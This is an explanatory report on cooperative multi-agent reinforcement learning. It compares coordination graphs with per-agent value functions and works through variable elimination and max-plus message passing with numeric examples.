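# Coordination graphs and per-agent value functions in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

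## What problem do both approaches solve?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment and learn from experience to maximise a shared reward. An agent is anything that picks actions, such as a robot, a traffic signal or a unit in a computer game. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) lists traffic control and running a factory as applications, and *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) adds power grids, drone swarms and taxi fleets. Such teams are hard to train because the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do at the same moment. For example, *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) mentions robots that must coordinate so that no two select the same resource, so whether a robot should select a resource depends on what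 the others choose.

Coordination graphs and per-agent value functions are two ways of handling this dependence. A coordination graph records which agents are affected by one another's actions, while per-agent value functions score each agent's actions separately. Both use the same model of decision-making and mostly the same learning rule.

### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a decision-maker who acts in an uncertain world over a series of time steps. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability that state $s'$ follows when the decision-maker takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the aim is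 to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

One can model a team as a single large MDP by replacing the single action with a *joint action* $\mathbf{a} = (a_1,\dots,a_n)$, which contains one action for every agent, all chosen at the same time step. *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and Parr, 2001) calls this the obvious approach. The reward in this MDP is the total for all the agents. Every agent receives this one number, the *team reward*, and cannot tell from it how much its own action contributed. Some of the work on coordination graphs assumes a richer signal. In *Collaborative Multiagent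 Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation* (Kok and Vlassis, 2006), each agent receives an individual reward, and the team's reward is the sum of these. A learner that observes the separate rewards has more information than one that observes only the total, so results from the two settings are not directly comparable.

The *joint value function*, or Q-function, $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the expected discounted team reward when the team takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. What the team does afterwards matters too. If it behaves optimally from then on, the function satisfies the Bellman equation:

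$$Q^*(s,\mathbf{a}) = R(s,\mathbf{a}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a}) \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q^*(s',\mathbf{a}').$$

The first term on the right is the immediate reward. The second is the best value the team can obtain from the next state, averaged over the states that may follow. A team that has this function can act optimally without planning ahead by taking the *greedy action*, the joint action with the highest value in state $s$, $\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q(s,\mathbf{a})$.

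Usually nobody knows the transition and reward functions in advance. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan set out in 1992, estimates the Q-function from experience alone. The learner starts with a table of arbitrary values, takes a joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$, observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and then corrects one entry of the table:

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow Q(s,\mathbf{a}) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q(s',\mathbf{a}') - Q(s,\mathbf{a})\right].$$

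The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and the one calculated from the latest step. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the fraction of this gap that the update closes. Suppose the entry is 5, the reward is 2, the best entry in the next state is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The new estimate is $2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 11$, so the error is 6 and the entry moves to $5 + 0.1 \times 6 = 5.6$.

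A learner that always took the greedy action might never discover a better one, so it commonly acts *ε-greedily*: it takes a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. According to Kok and Vlassis, the estimates converge to the optimal values when every combination of state and action has its own entry and the learner samples every action infinitely often. A single agent with six actions can come fairly close to meeting these conditions.

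### The number of joint actions

A table that stores a value for every joint action quickly becomes too large as a team grows. Eight agents with six actions each have $6^8 = 1{,}679{,}616$ joint actions, and the table needs that many entries for every state. Each further agent multiplies the number by six, so ten agents have over 60 million joint actions. Kok and Vlassis give an example with seven agents, which needs almost 280,000 values per state. If each of those agents kept a table for only its own six actions, the team would need 42 values per state.

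This growth causes two difficulties, the first of which is learning. A team of eight would have to visit a state 1,679,616 times to try every joint action there once, and a single trial is poor evidence where rewards are random. Neural networks help somewhat. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a network whose parameters are trained to reduce the squared temporal-difference error, so experience with one state can improve the estimates for similar states. Böhmer and colleagues argue that an efficient method for teams must also generalise over joint actions, as image-processing networks generalise over pictures. But it is less obvious which joint actions count as similar, so Kok and Vlassis considered function approximation less applicable to large action sets and used tables.

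The other difficulty is search. Even with a perfect value function, a team must still find the joint action with the highest value. Without some structure to exploit, it has to evaluate all $m^n$ joint actions for $n$ agents with $m$ actions each. A standard DQN has one output per action, so it computes all the values in a single pass, but for the team of eight it would need 1,679,616 outputs. The search is also needed during learning, because the learning rule contains the term $\max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q(s',\mathbf{a}')$, and each update therefore requires a search in the next state. If that search misses the best joint action, the learner corrects its estimate towards a number that is too low.

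A method can solve one of these difficulties without solving the other. A network that takes the joint action as an input can score any combination of actions quickly, and may generalise well to combinations the team has never tried, but it offers no quick way to find the best one. Kok and Vlassis devote the first half of their article to the reverse case, in which the values are already given and the agents only have to find the joint action that maximises them.

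### When agents see only part of the state

The model so far lets every agent observe the full state, but agents in real teams often cannot. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of robotic soccer, where players have a limited ability to communicate during play and may each have different information about the game. The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, models such cases by adding to the MDP a set of possible observations for each agent and the probabilities of those observations. At every step the agents choose their actions simultaneously, and the joint action produces one team reward and a new state. The agents do not see this state, and each agent $i$ receives only its own observation $o_i$.

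An agent in a Dec-POMDP generally needs to remember the past, because one observation can fit several states that call for different actions, and only earlier events can distinguish them. In the mazes that Sunehag and colleagues built, an agent sees two squares to either side and four squares ahead, and the maps contain symmetries, so different places can look the same. The agent's policy therefore maps its *history* $h_i$, the sequence of its own past actions and observations, to its next action. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that policies based on the latest observation alone can be arbitrarily worse than policies based on histories, although they do well where the past is of little help. In practice, most learners use a recurrent neural network, which updates a summary of the history at each step. The learning rule is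 the same, except that histories replace states.

In addition to the growth in joint actions, the number of possible joint policies grows with the length of the agents' observation histories. Take two agents, each with two actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, an agent can face $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ different observation histories, which gives it $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies and the pair 16,384. Over four steps, the pair has more than a billion. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy is NEXP-hard even for two agents, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance, although such algorithms exist for ordinary MDPs. This result applies to exact planning in the worst case with a fully known model. Practical learning methods aim for good policies rather than provably optimal ones.

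Partial observation also removes an easy way to coordinate. If all the agents observe the full state and hold the same Q-function, each can compute the greedy joint action and carry out its own part, provided they break ties the same way. Agents with different histories cannot do this without communicating, because they start from different information.

### Three ways to write the team's value

The most general form is a single function of the state and every agent's action, $Q(s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$. It can represent any pattern of values, but it doesn't reduce either difficulty.

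A second form is a sum of functions over small groups of agents,

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_k Q_k(s,\mathbf{a}_{C_k}),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{C_k}$ stands for the actions of the agents in group $C_k$. This is the form that a coordination graph depicts. It suits problems in which an agent's action matters directly to only a few others. In Kok and Vlassis's example of a computer network, each machine depends only on itself and the machines to which it has a connection. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists sensor networks, wind farms and mobile networks as further cases. The groups need not reflect such knowledge, however. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same premise, that an agent's reward depends on a small set of neighbours, and then uses a graph that contains every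 pair of agents.

The third form gives each agent a function of its own history and action, $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$. Each agent picks the action with the highest value under its own function, without consulting the other agents. Independent Q-learning trains these functions separately, whereas Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition networks (VDN) train them together so that their sum approximates the team's value.

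For eight agents with six actions each, the sizes differ by orders of magnitude:

| Form | Values for one state (or one history per agent) |
|---|---|
| One function of all eight actions | 1,679,616 |
| Sum over all 28 pairs of agents | 28 × 36 = 1,008 |
| Sum over 8 pairs, with the agents in a ring | 8 × 36 = 288 |
| One function per agent | 8 × 6 = 48 |

These savings limit what the functions can represent, since 48 numbers cannot reproduce every possible pattern of 1,679,616. A sum over small groups also traditionally requires a designer to specify, before learning starts, which agents' actions and which parts of the state enter each function. Per-agent value functions don't require this. Sunehag and colleagues learn them from the team reward alone and treat information about each agent's role as optional.

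### Two meanings of "local Q function"

The phrase "local Q function" has different meanings in the two literatures. For Guestrin, Koller and Parr, an agent's local Q function is that agent's contribution to the team's total, and it may depend on other agents' actions as well as the agent's own. In their example with four agents, the function of agent 1 is $Q_1(a_1,a_2)$, so agent 1 cannot evaluate its own action until it knows what agent 2 will do. For Amato, an agent's local Q-function depends only on that agent's own history and action. Kok and Vlassis use the term in both senses within a few pages. Their formula for independent learners sums terms $Q_i(s,a_i)$, while the one for coordination graphs sums terms $Q_i(s_i,\mathbf{a}_i)$, where the bold $\mathbf{a}_i$ stands for the actions of agent $i$ and the agents it depends on. A reader who overlooks the bold type could think the two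 methods are nearly the same.

In this report, a *local function* is one term of a joint value function written as a sum, and its *scope* is the set of state variables and agents' actions it depends on. A *per-agent value function* depends only on one agent's past and present observations and that agent's own action. Guestrin's $Q_1(a_1,a_2)$ is a local function. It is not a per-agent value function, despite its single-agent index, because its scope contains two agents' actions.

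## What is a coordination graph, and how does it give the best joint action?

A coordination graph shows which agents have to choose their actions together. It is built from a joint value function written as a sum of local functions. Each agent is a node, and an edge joins two agents if the actions of both appear in the same local function. A procedure called variable elimination uses this sum to find the best joint action exactly, and on a sparse graph it does so without trying every joint action. It needs the local functions as input, and these can come from a known model of the environment or from learning.

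### Local functions and their scopes

Guestrin and colleagues begin with a team that makes a single decision, so the scope of each local function contains only agents' actions. They then let scopes include state variables. In any particular state, the agents fill in the current values of those variables. This leaves a sum of functions of actions only, as before, so the notation can omit the state.

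In their example with four agents, the full sum is

$$Q = Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_3(a_1,a_3) + Q_4(a_3,a_4).$$

The scope of $Q_1$ contains agents 1 and 2, so the graph has an edge between them. The other three functions give the edges 2–4, 1–3 and 3–4, and the four edges form a loop. Agents 1 and 4 have no edge between them because no local function contains both their actions. They still affect each other indirectly, since agent 4's best action depends on what agent 2 does, and agent 2's best action depends on what agent 1 does.

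Guestrin and colleagues leave the functions in this example unspecified. Suppose that each agent chooses between actions 0 and 1, and that the functions have these values:

| Actions, in the order written | $Q_1(a_1,a_2)$ | $Q_2(a_2,a_4)$ | $Q_3(a_1,a_3)$ | $Q_4(a_3,a_4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No joint action maximizes every function. For example, agents 1 and 2 do best together when both choose 1, but agents 1 and 3 do best together when agent 1 chooses 0.

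A scope can also contain more than two agents. A function of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ adds three edges to the graph, forming a triangle. Three separate functions, one for each pair of these actions, add the same edges, so the two cases produce the same graph. Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2011), in *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games*, distinguish them by drawing each local function as a hyper-edge, which can join any number of nodes.

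### Utilities and payoffs

Much of the later work allows only functions of one or two agents' actions. The joint value function then has the form

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i} f_i(s,a_i) + \sum_{(i,j)\in E} f_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j),$$

where $E$ is the set of edges. Böhmer and colleagues call $f_i$ the *utility function* of agent $i$ and $f_{ij}$ the *payoff function* of the edge between $i$ and $j$. They also divide the first sum by the number of agents and the second by the number of edges. This isn't strictly necessary, but it may help when a team reuses learned functions on a different graph. If the graph has no edges, only the utilities remain, and the form is the same as in value-decomposition networks.

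Restricting the functions to pairs limits both their number and their size. Eight agents form 28 pairs but 56 groups of three, and with six actions per agent, a pair needs 36 values while a group of three needs 216. Kok and Vlassis point out that a larger function can always be converted into pairwise ones by adding an artificial agent, each of whose actions represents one combination of the group's actions. Extra payoff functions then force each real agent's action to match its part of the combination. The artificial agent for a group of three would have 216 actions, so the conversion does not make the problem smaller.

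The same joint value function can have several coordination graphs. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* notes that adding edges to a valid graph gives another valid graph, because the new payoff functions can be zero. An agent with at least one edge doesn't need a utility function, because its utility can be added to the payoff function on one of its edges. Values can also move between payoff functions. In the loop, adding 5 to $Q_1$ whenever agent 2 chooses action 1, and subtracting 5 from $Q_2$ in the same cases, leaves every total unchanged. The values in a single local function therefore don't reliably show how much an agent contributes to the team.

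### The same structure in game theory

Game theorists use similar graphs for players with separate interests. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2001) introduced *graphical games*, in which each player's payoff depends only on the player's own action and those of its neighbours in the graph. In a *polymatrix game*, this payoff is also a sum of payoffs from two-player games, one with each neighbour. Not every graphical game is a polymatrix game. *Separable games* (2020) gives the example of the best-shot public good game, in which a player benefits if at least one person in the neighbourhood provides some good. The benefit is the same whether one neighbour provides it or two do, but a sum over edges would count both.

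Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes graphical games and coordination graphs as the same construction. This is true only for some ways of dividing the payoff among the agents. When every agent receives the whole team value, each agent's payoff depends on everyone's action, so the game's graph connects every agent to every other. Oliehoek and colleagues therefore see a "crucial difference" between the two: in a coordination graph the common payoff splits into a sum, while in a graphical game each player's payoff involves few players and need not split.

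For pairwise functions, the match becomes exact if each agent receives only the payoffs on its own edges and both agents on an edge receive the same amount. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) calls this a network coordination game. Each edge's payoff is counted for two agents, so the agents' total payoff is twice the team's value (with any utilities absorbed into the edges), and the same joint action maximises both.

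The correspondence helps explain why the best joint action is hard to find. When a player in a network coordination game switches actions, their own payoff and the team's value change by exactly the same amount, because payoffs on edges that don't involve that player stay the same. A Nash equilibrium, a joint action from which no player can gain by switching alone, is therefore also a local optimum of the team's value. *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (2023) gives a more general version of this result for polymatrix games in which every edge has a potential, a single function that tracks both players' gains from switching.

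A local optimum can be worth much less than the best joint action. In the loop, the joint action $(0,0,1,0)$ is worth $1+2+2+1 = 6$. If any one agent switches, the total falls to 3, but if all four switch at once, it rises to 8. A team that improves one action at a time can therefore get stuck at 6. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* has a smaller example, in which three agents on a line can settle on a value of 1.2 when 2 is available.

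### Variable elimination, step by step

Variable elimination maximises over one agent's action at a time, which avoids scoring every joint action. This works because $\max(x+y,\,x+z) = x+\max(y,z)$, so a term that doesn't depend on an agent's action can stay outside the maximisation over that action.

Guestrin and colleagues start with agent 4. Only $Q_2$ and $Q_4$ contain $a_4$, so the problem becomes

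$$\max_{a_1,a_2,a_3}\Big[Q_1(a_1,a_2)+Q_3(a_1,a_3)+\max_{a_4}\big(Q_2(a_2,a_4)+Q_4(a_3,a_4)\big)\Big].$$

Agent 4 cannot yet pick an action, because the best one depends on agents 2 and 3. It can, however, work out the best reply to each of their combinations. Let $e_4(a_2,a_3)$ be the value of the inner maximum:

| $a_2,a_3$ | $Q_2+Q_4$ if $a_4=0$ | $Q_2+Q_4$ if $a_4=1$ | $e_4$ | Best $a_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
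| 0, 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

The function $e_4$ now replaces $Q_2$ and $Q_4$, and agent 4 leaves the graph. Because the scope of $e_4$ contains agents 2 and 3, the graph gains an edge between them that it did not have before:

| | Edges |
|---|---|
| Before eliminating agent 4 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 3–4 |
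| After eliminating agent 4 | 1–2, 1–3, **2–3** |

Agents 2 and 3 shared no local function, but agent 4's best action depends on what both of them do. Once agent 4 is eliminated, agents 2 and 3 depend directly on each other.

Agent 3 goes next. The functions that contain $a_3$ are $Q_3$ and the new $e_4$, so $e_3(a_1,a_2)=\max_{a_3}[Q_3(a_1,a_3)+e_4(a_2,a_3)]$:

| $a_1,a_2$ | $Q_3+e_4$ if $a_3=0$ | $Q_3+e_4$ if $a_3=1$ | $e_3$ | Best $a_3$ |
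|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 5 | 0 |

For agent 2, the remaining functions are $Q_1$ and $e_3$, which give $e_2(a_1)=\max_{a_2}[Q_1(a_1,a_2)+e_3(a_1,a_2)]$:

| $a_1$ | $Q_1+e_3$ if $a_2=0$ | $Q_1+e_3$ if $a_2=1$ | $e_2$ | Best $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
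| 0 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 8 | 1 |

Only agent 1 remains. It compares 6 with 8 and chooses action 1, so the highest value the team can reach is 8. The 6 in the other row is the value of the local optimum $(0,0,1,0)$, which is the best the team can do if agent 1 chooses action 0.

The other agents then find their actions by reading the tables in reverse order. Given $a_1=1$, agent 2's best action is 1. Given $a_1=1$ and $a_2=1$, agent 3's is 0, and given $a_2=1$ and $a_3=0$, agent 4's is 1. The best joint action is therefore $(1,1,0,1)$. Adding up the original functions confirms that its value is $3+1+1+3=8$.

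The same step works for any sum of local functions. Eliminating an agent means adding together all the functions whose scopes contain it, then maximising over its action. The resulting function's scope contains every other agent in the scopes of the functions it replaces.

This method is much older than coordination graphs. Bertelè and Brioschi described it in 1972 as non-serial dynamic programming, a form of dynamic programming for problems whose parts do not follow a single sequence. The same steps can find the most probable combination of values in a Bayesian network, which represents a probability distribution over many variables as a product of small conditional distributions. There the method maximises a product, whereas a team maximises a sum, but taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Dechter (1996), in *Bucket elimination*, brought several such algorithms into a common form,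 and Oliehoek and colleagues treat non-serial dynamic programming, variable elimination and bucket elimination as names for one method. Guestrin and colleagues acknowledged these origins, but believed they were the first to use the method to coordinate the decisions of collaborating agents.

### Why the order changes the cost but not the answer

Each elimination replaces a maximisation problem with a smaller one that has the same maximum. Maximising over $a_4$ and then $a_3$ gives the same result as maximising over $a_3$ and then $a_4$, so the team can eliminate agents in any order and still find the highest value. Guestrin (2003), in *Planning Under Uncertainty in Complex Structured Environments*, states this as a theorem. If several joint actions share the highest value, the one the team finds may depend on the elimination order and on how ties are broken.

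The elimination order does affect the amount of computation, because it determines how large the intermediate functions become. For example, suppose eight agents with six actions each form a star, in which one central agent shares an edge with each of the other seven and there are no other edges. Eliminating an outer agent produces a function of the central agent's action alone, so if the team eliminates all the outer agents first, it evaluates $7\times 36 + 6 = 258$ combinations in total. If it eliminates the central agent first, it must evaluate all 1,679,616 joint actions to compute a function of the other seven agents' actions.

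Finding the best elimination order is NP-complete, according to Kok and Vlassis, so no known method does it efficiently for every graph. They mention that eliminating the agent with the fewest neighbours first often works well. On the star, this means starting with the outer agents. The order depends only on the graph, so a team whose graph stays fixed can choose an order once and reuse it in every state.

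### Induced width and the cost of the search

Suppose each agent has $m$ actions, and the agent being eliminated has $k$ neighbours left in the graph, including any it gained from earlier eliminations. Eliminating it creates a function with $m^k$ entries, one for each combination of the neighbours' actions. Computing each entry involves comparing the agent's $m$ actions, so the step evaluates $m^{k+1}$ combinations.

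The largest $k$ during the procedure is the *induced width* of the order. The induced width of the graph, also called its treewidth, is the smallest induced width of any order. With $n$ agents and an order of induced width $w$, the search evaluates at most $n\,m^{w+1}$ combinations. The computation therefore grows exponentially with the induced width but, for a fixed width, only linearly with the number of agents. Dechter gives an example with six variables in which one order has an induced width of 2 and its reverse has 3. Kok and Vlassis define induced width as the size of the largest fully connected group that forms during elimination. Their number is one higher because that group includes the agent being eliminated.

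In the loop of four agents, agent 4 has two neighbours when it leaves. Agent 3 also has two, because of the new edge, while agent 2 has one and agent 1 has none. The total number of evaluations is

$$m^3+m^3+m^2+m = 2m^3+m^2+m.$$

With ten actions per agent, elimination evaluates 2,110 combinations, compared with 10,000 for a search through all joint actions. With two actions per agent, it evaluates 22, more than the 16 in a full search. Elimination needs fewer evaluations than a full search once each agent has at least three actions, where the counts are 66 and 81.

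The two methods can also be compared by arithmetic operations, since evaluating a full joint action means adding four numbers, while each evaluation during elimination adds at most two. For the same loop with two values per variable, Guestrin reports 63 operations for the full search (48 additions and 15 comparisons) and 23 for elimination. Counting elimination in the same way gives 20 additions and 11 comparisons, for a total of 31 rather than 23. This is still about half the arithmetic of the full search, though the saving hardly matters on a problem this small.

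The savings are very large when the graph is long and thin. A chain, like any other tree with at least one edge, has an induced width of 1, and a ring has a width of 2 however many agents it contains. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a chain of 20 agents with five actions each has about $9.5\times10^{13}$ joint actions, but elimination takes only 475 operations.

The induced width can be high even when each agent has few neighbours. In a square grid of 100 agents, none has more than four neighbours, but the induced width is 10 because eliminating agents keeps adding edges between others that were originally far apart. With six actions per agent, eliminating an agent that has 10 neighbours at that point requires evaluating $6^{11}$ action combinations, or about 363 million.

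### Saving memory and saving search

Garrido-Merchán describes the savings in memory and in search as independent, since storage depends on the sizes of the local functions while the cost of the search depends on how they overlap. The difference is easy to see for eight agents with six actions each:

| Form of the value function | Values to store | Evaluations to find the best joint action |
|---|---|---|
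| Pairwise, agents in a chain | 252 | 258 |
| Pairwise, agents in a ring | 288 | 1,338 |
| Pairwise, all 28 pairs | 1,008 | 2,015,538 |
| One function of all eight actions | 1,679,616 | 1,679,616 |

Going from a chain to all 28 pairs multiplies the storage by four and the number of combinations evaluated by almost 8,000. The functions still fit in 1,008 numbers, but variable elimination now evaluates more combinations than a search through all the joint actions. It also loses much of the memory saving, because eliminating the first agent creates a table with $6^7 = 279{,}936$ entries. Teams with graphs this dense usually use an approximate search instead, such as the message-passing method max-plus.

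## What if the graph is too densely connected for an exact search?

When variable elimination is too slow, a team usually settles for a good joint action instead of the best one. The standard method is *max-plus*, also known as max-sum, in which neighbouring agents repeatedly exchange short lists of numbers. It is exact on trees and fast on most graphs, but it can miss the best joint action on graphs with loops. In a newer approach from 2025, agents choose one after another, each considering some of the earlier choices.

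### Why no exact method is fast on every graph

Variable elimination takes time exponential in the induced width because it builds large intermediate tables. Another exact algorithm might run in polynomial time on some of these graphs, but almost certainly not on all of them, because finding the best joint action on a general coordination graph is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and researchers have tried for decades to find one for many of those problems without success.

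Two actions per agent are enough to make the search hard. Suppose each edge adds 1 to the team's value if its two agents choose different actions, and 0 otherwise. The agents' choices split them into two groups, and the team's value is the number of edges between the groups. Maximising it is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. Even on a triangle, at least one edge adds 0, because two of the three agents must choose the same action.

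Whether an exact search is practical depends on the payoffs as well as the graph. In *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games*, Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023) consider agents with two actions each. They show that the search reduces to a minimum-cut problem if, on every edge, the two payoffs for equal actions add up to at least as much as the two payoffs for different actions. Fast algorithms solve that problem however dense the graph is. Learned payoff functions need not satisfy this condition, and many tasks reward agents for doing different things.

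Approximate search is still hard in the worst case. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* that even guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best value is NP-hard. The fraction in their proof shrinks as the number of actions grows, so the result mainly concerns agents with many actions. In the maximum-cut example, agents that choose at random cut half the edges on average. All these results concern the hardest possible payoffs, and an approximate method may do much better on the payoffs a team actually has.

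### What the messages contain

Max-plus comes from the study of probabilistic models, where a closely related method searches for the most probable combination of values. For a team with utilities $f_i$ and payoff functions $f_{ij}$, Kok and Vlassis define the message from agent $i$ to its neighbour $j$ as

$$\mu_{ij}(a_j)=\max_{a_i}\Big[f_i(a_i)+f_{ij}(a_i,a_j)+\sum_{k\in\Gamma(i)\setminus j}\mu_{ki}(a_i)\Big]+c_{ij}.$$

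Here $\Gamma(i)\setminus j$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbours other than $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is a constant that matters only on graphs with loops. The message contains one number for each action of agent $j$. On a tree, the number for $a_j$ is the most that agent $i$ and the other agents on its side of the edge can contribute if agent $j$ chooses $a_j$. The sum leaves out the message from $j$ to $i$ because otherwise agent $j$ would receive its own information back and count it twice.

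For a small example, take the four-agent loop from the previous section and remove agent 3. Agents 1, 2 and 4 now form a line with agent 2 in the middle, and the payoff functions $Q_1(a_1,a_2)$ and $Q_2(a_2,a_4)$ remain. Agents 1 and 4 have no other neighbours, so they can send their final messages at once. Agent 2 then uses the message from agent 4 to calculate its own message to agent 1:

| Message | If the receiver chooses 0 | If the receiver chooses 1 |
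|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | max(1, 0) = 1 | max(0, 3) = 3 |
| 4 to 2 | max(2, 0) = 2 | max(0, 1) = 1 |
| 2 to 1 | max(1 + 2, 0 + 1) = 3 | max(0 + 2, 3 + 1) = 4 |

To choose an action, each agent adds its utility to its incoming messages. There are no utilities here, so agent 2 gets $1+2=3$ for action 0 and $3+1=4$ for action 1. These are the best totals the team can reach with each of agent 2's actions. Agent 1 also compares 3 with 4, and so does agent 4 once it receives agent 2's message. All three choose action 1, and the team receives 4.

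The agents can decide separately like this only if the best joint action is unique. For example, if two agents earn a reward of 1 whenever they both choose the same one of two actions, the two actions tie, and the agents may break the tie differently. Kok and Vlassis solve this by having agents announce their choices in a fixed order, so that later agents can adapt to earlier ones.

On a tree, max-plus performs the same computation as variable elimination if the agents send messages first in the elimination order and then in reverse. On graphs with loops, variable elimination can add edges and build tables over several agents' actions, while each max-plus message covers only one agent's actions and travels along an original edge. In the square grid of 100 agents with six actions each, eliminating a single agent can require 363 million evaluations. Max-plus sends two messages along each of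 the 180 edges and evaluates 36 action pairs per message, for a total of 12,960 evaluations per round.

### What goes wrong on loops

On a loop, the information an agent sends eventually comes back to it through other agents. Suppose messages in the full four-agent loop start at zero and travel from agent 1 to 2, 4, 3 and back to 1. Agent 1's message to agent 2 is (1, 3) on the first lap, (8, 11) on the second and (16, 19) on the third. Every further lap adds 8, the value of the best joint action, to both entries because the messages count the same payoffs again. The entries no longer measure what the team can earn, but the gap between them settles at 3, so in this case the agents still choose the best joint action.

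The usual way to stop this growth is to normalise each message by subtracting the average of its entries, which is the purpose of $c_{ij}$. This changes the values of all the receiver's actions by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one looks best. According to Böhmer and colleagues, normalised messages often converge on graphs with loops, but convergence isn't guaranteed.

The messages can fail to settle when three agents form a triangle. Suppose each edge adds 1 to the team's total if its two agents choose differently, and each agent adds 0.2 if it chooses action 1 rather than 0. The best joint action has two agents choosing 1 and the third choosing 0, for a total of 2.4. If all the agents send their messages simultaneously, with every message starting at zero, then after one round each agent expects the others to choose 1, so it prefers 0. After the next round all three prefer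 1, and they keep alternating between all choosing 0, which is worth 0, and all choosing 1, which is worth 0.6.

*Damping* reduces such swings by mixing each new message with the previous one. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses 70% of the new message and 30% of the old. In the triangle, this makes the messages converge, but to values that leave every agent indifferent between its two actions, so stable messages don't guarantee a good joint action. The problem in this example is perfect symmetry, which the agents can break by sending messages one at a time. Kok and Vlassis had agents send messages this way, in a new random order each round.

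Since the messages may never settle, implementations also limit the number of rounds. Kok and Vlassis's *anytime* version also calculates the team's actual value for the current joint action after each round and keeps the best joint action found so far. Böhmer and colleagues do the same. A central controller can calculate this value easily, but separate agents have to exchange extra messages to add up their payoffs. In the triangle, the anytime version with simultaneous messages would keep the joint action worth 0.6, because it can only choose among the joint actions that the messages propose.

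### Max-plus against variable elimination

Kok and Vlassis compared max-plus with variable elimination on 3,000 random graphs with 15 agents each. They generated 100 graphs for each number of edges from 8 to 37, spreading the edges evenly, so agents had about one to five neighbours on average. They used these graphs for three sets of problems. In the first, each agent had five actions and the payoffs came from a standard normal distribution. The second added one potentially extreme payoff on each edge, and the third gave each agent ten actions. Max-plus always ran for 100 rounds, and variable elimination removed the agent with the fewest neighbours first.

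Variable elimination was faster on sparse graphs, where agents had fewer than about 2.5 neighbours on average. Its running time then rose exponentially, while that of max-plus rose only linearly with the number of edges. This fits the induced widths, which averaged 1.2 for graphs with between one and two neighbours per agent and 6.4 for those with between four and five. On the densest graphs the average times were:

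| Actions per agent | Variable elimination | Max-plus, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.8 seconds | 10.18 milliseconds |
| 10 | 339.76 seconds | 31.61 milliseconds |

The second row understates the difference. With ten actions, variable elimination ran out of memory on 466 of the 700 graphs with more than four neighbours per agent, and Kok and Vlassis excluded these from the results. Their computer had 2 gigabytes of memory. A modern one could solve more of the graphs, but a slightly larger induced width would exhaust its memory too.

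They scored solution quality from 0 for the worst joint action to 1 for the best. Plain max-plus came close to 1 within a few rounds on graphs with fewer than two neighbours per agent. It did worse on denser graphs and with ten actions, and individual runs often swung between good and bad joint actions. The anytime version found near-optimal joint actions in all three sets, though it needed more rounds on the denser graphs. The scores slightly overstate solution quality, because the payoffs are symmetric around zero and a random joint action would score about 0.5. The scores also exclude the graphs on which variable elimination failed, since the optimum there was unknown.

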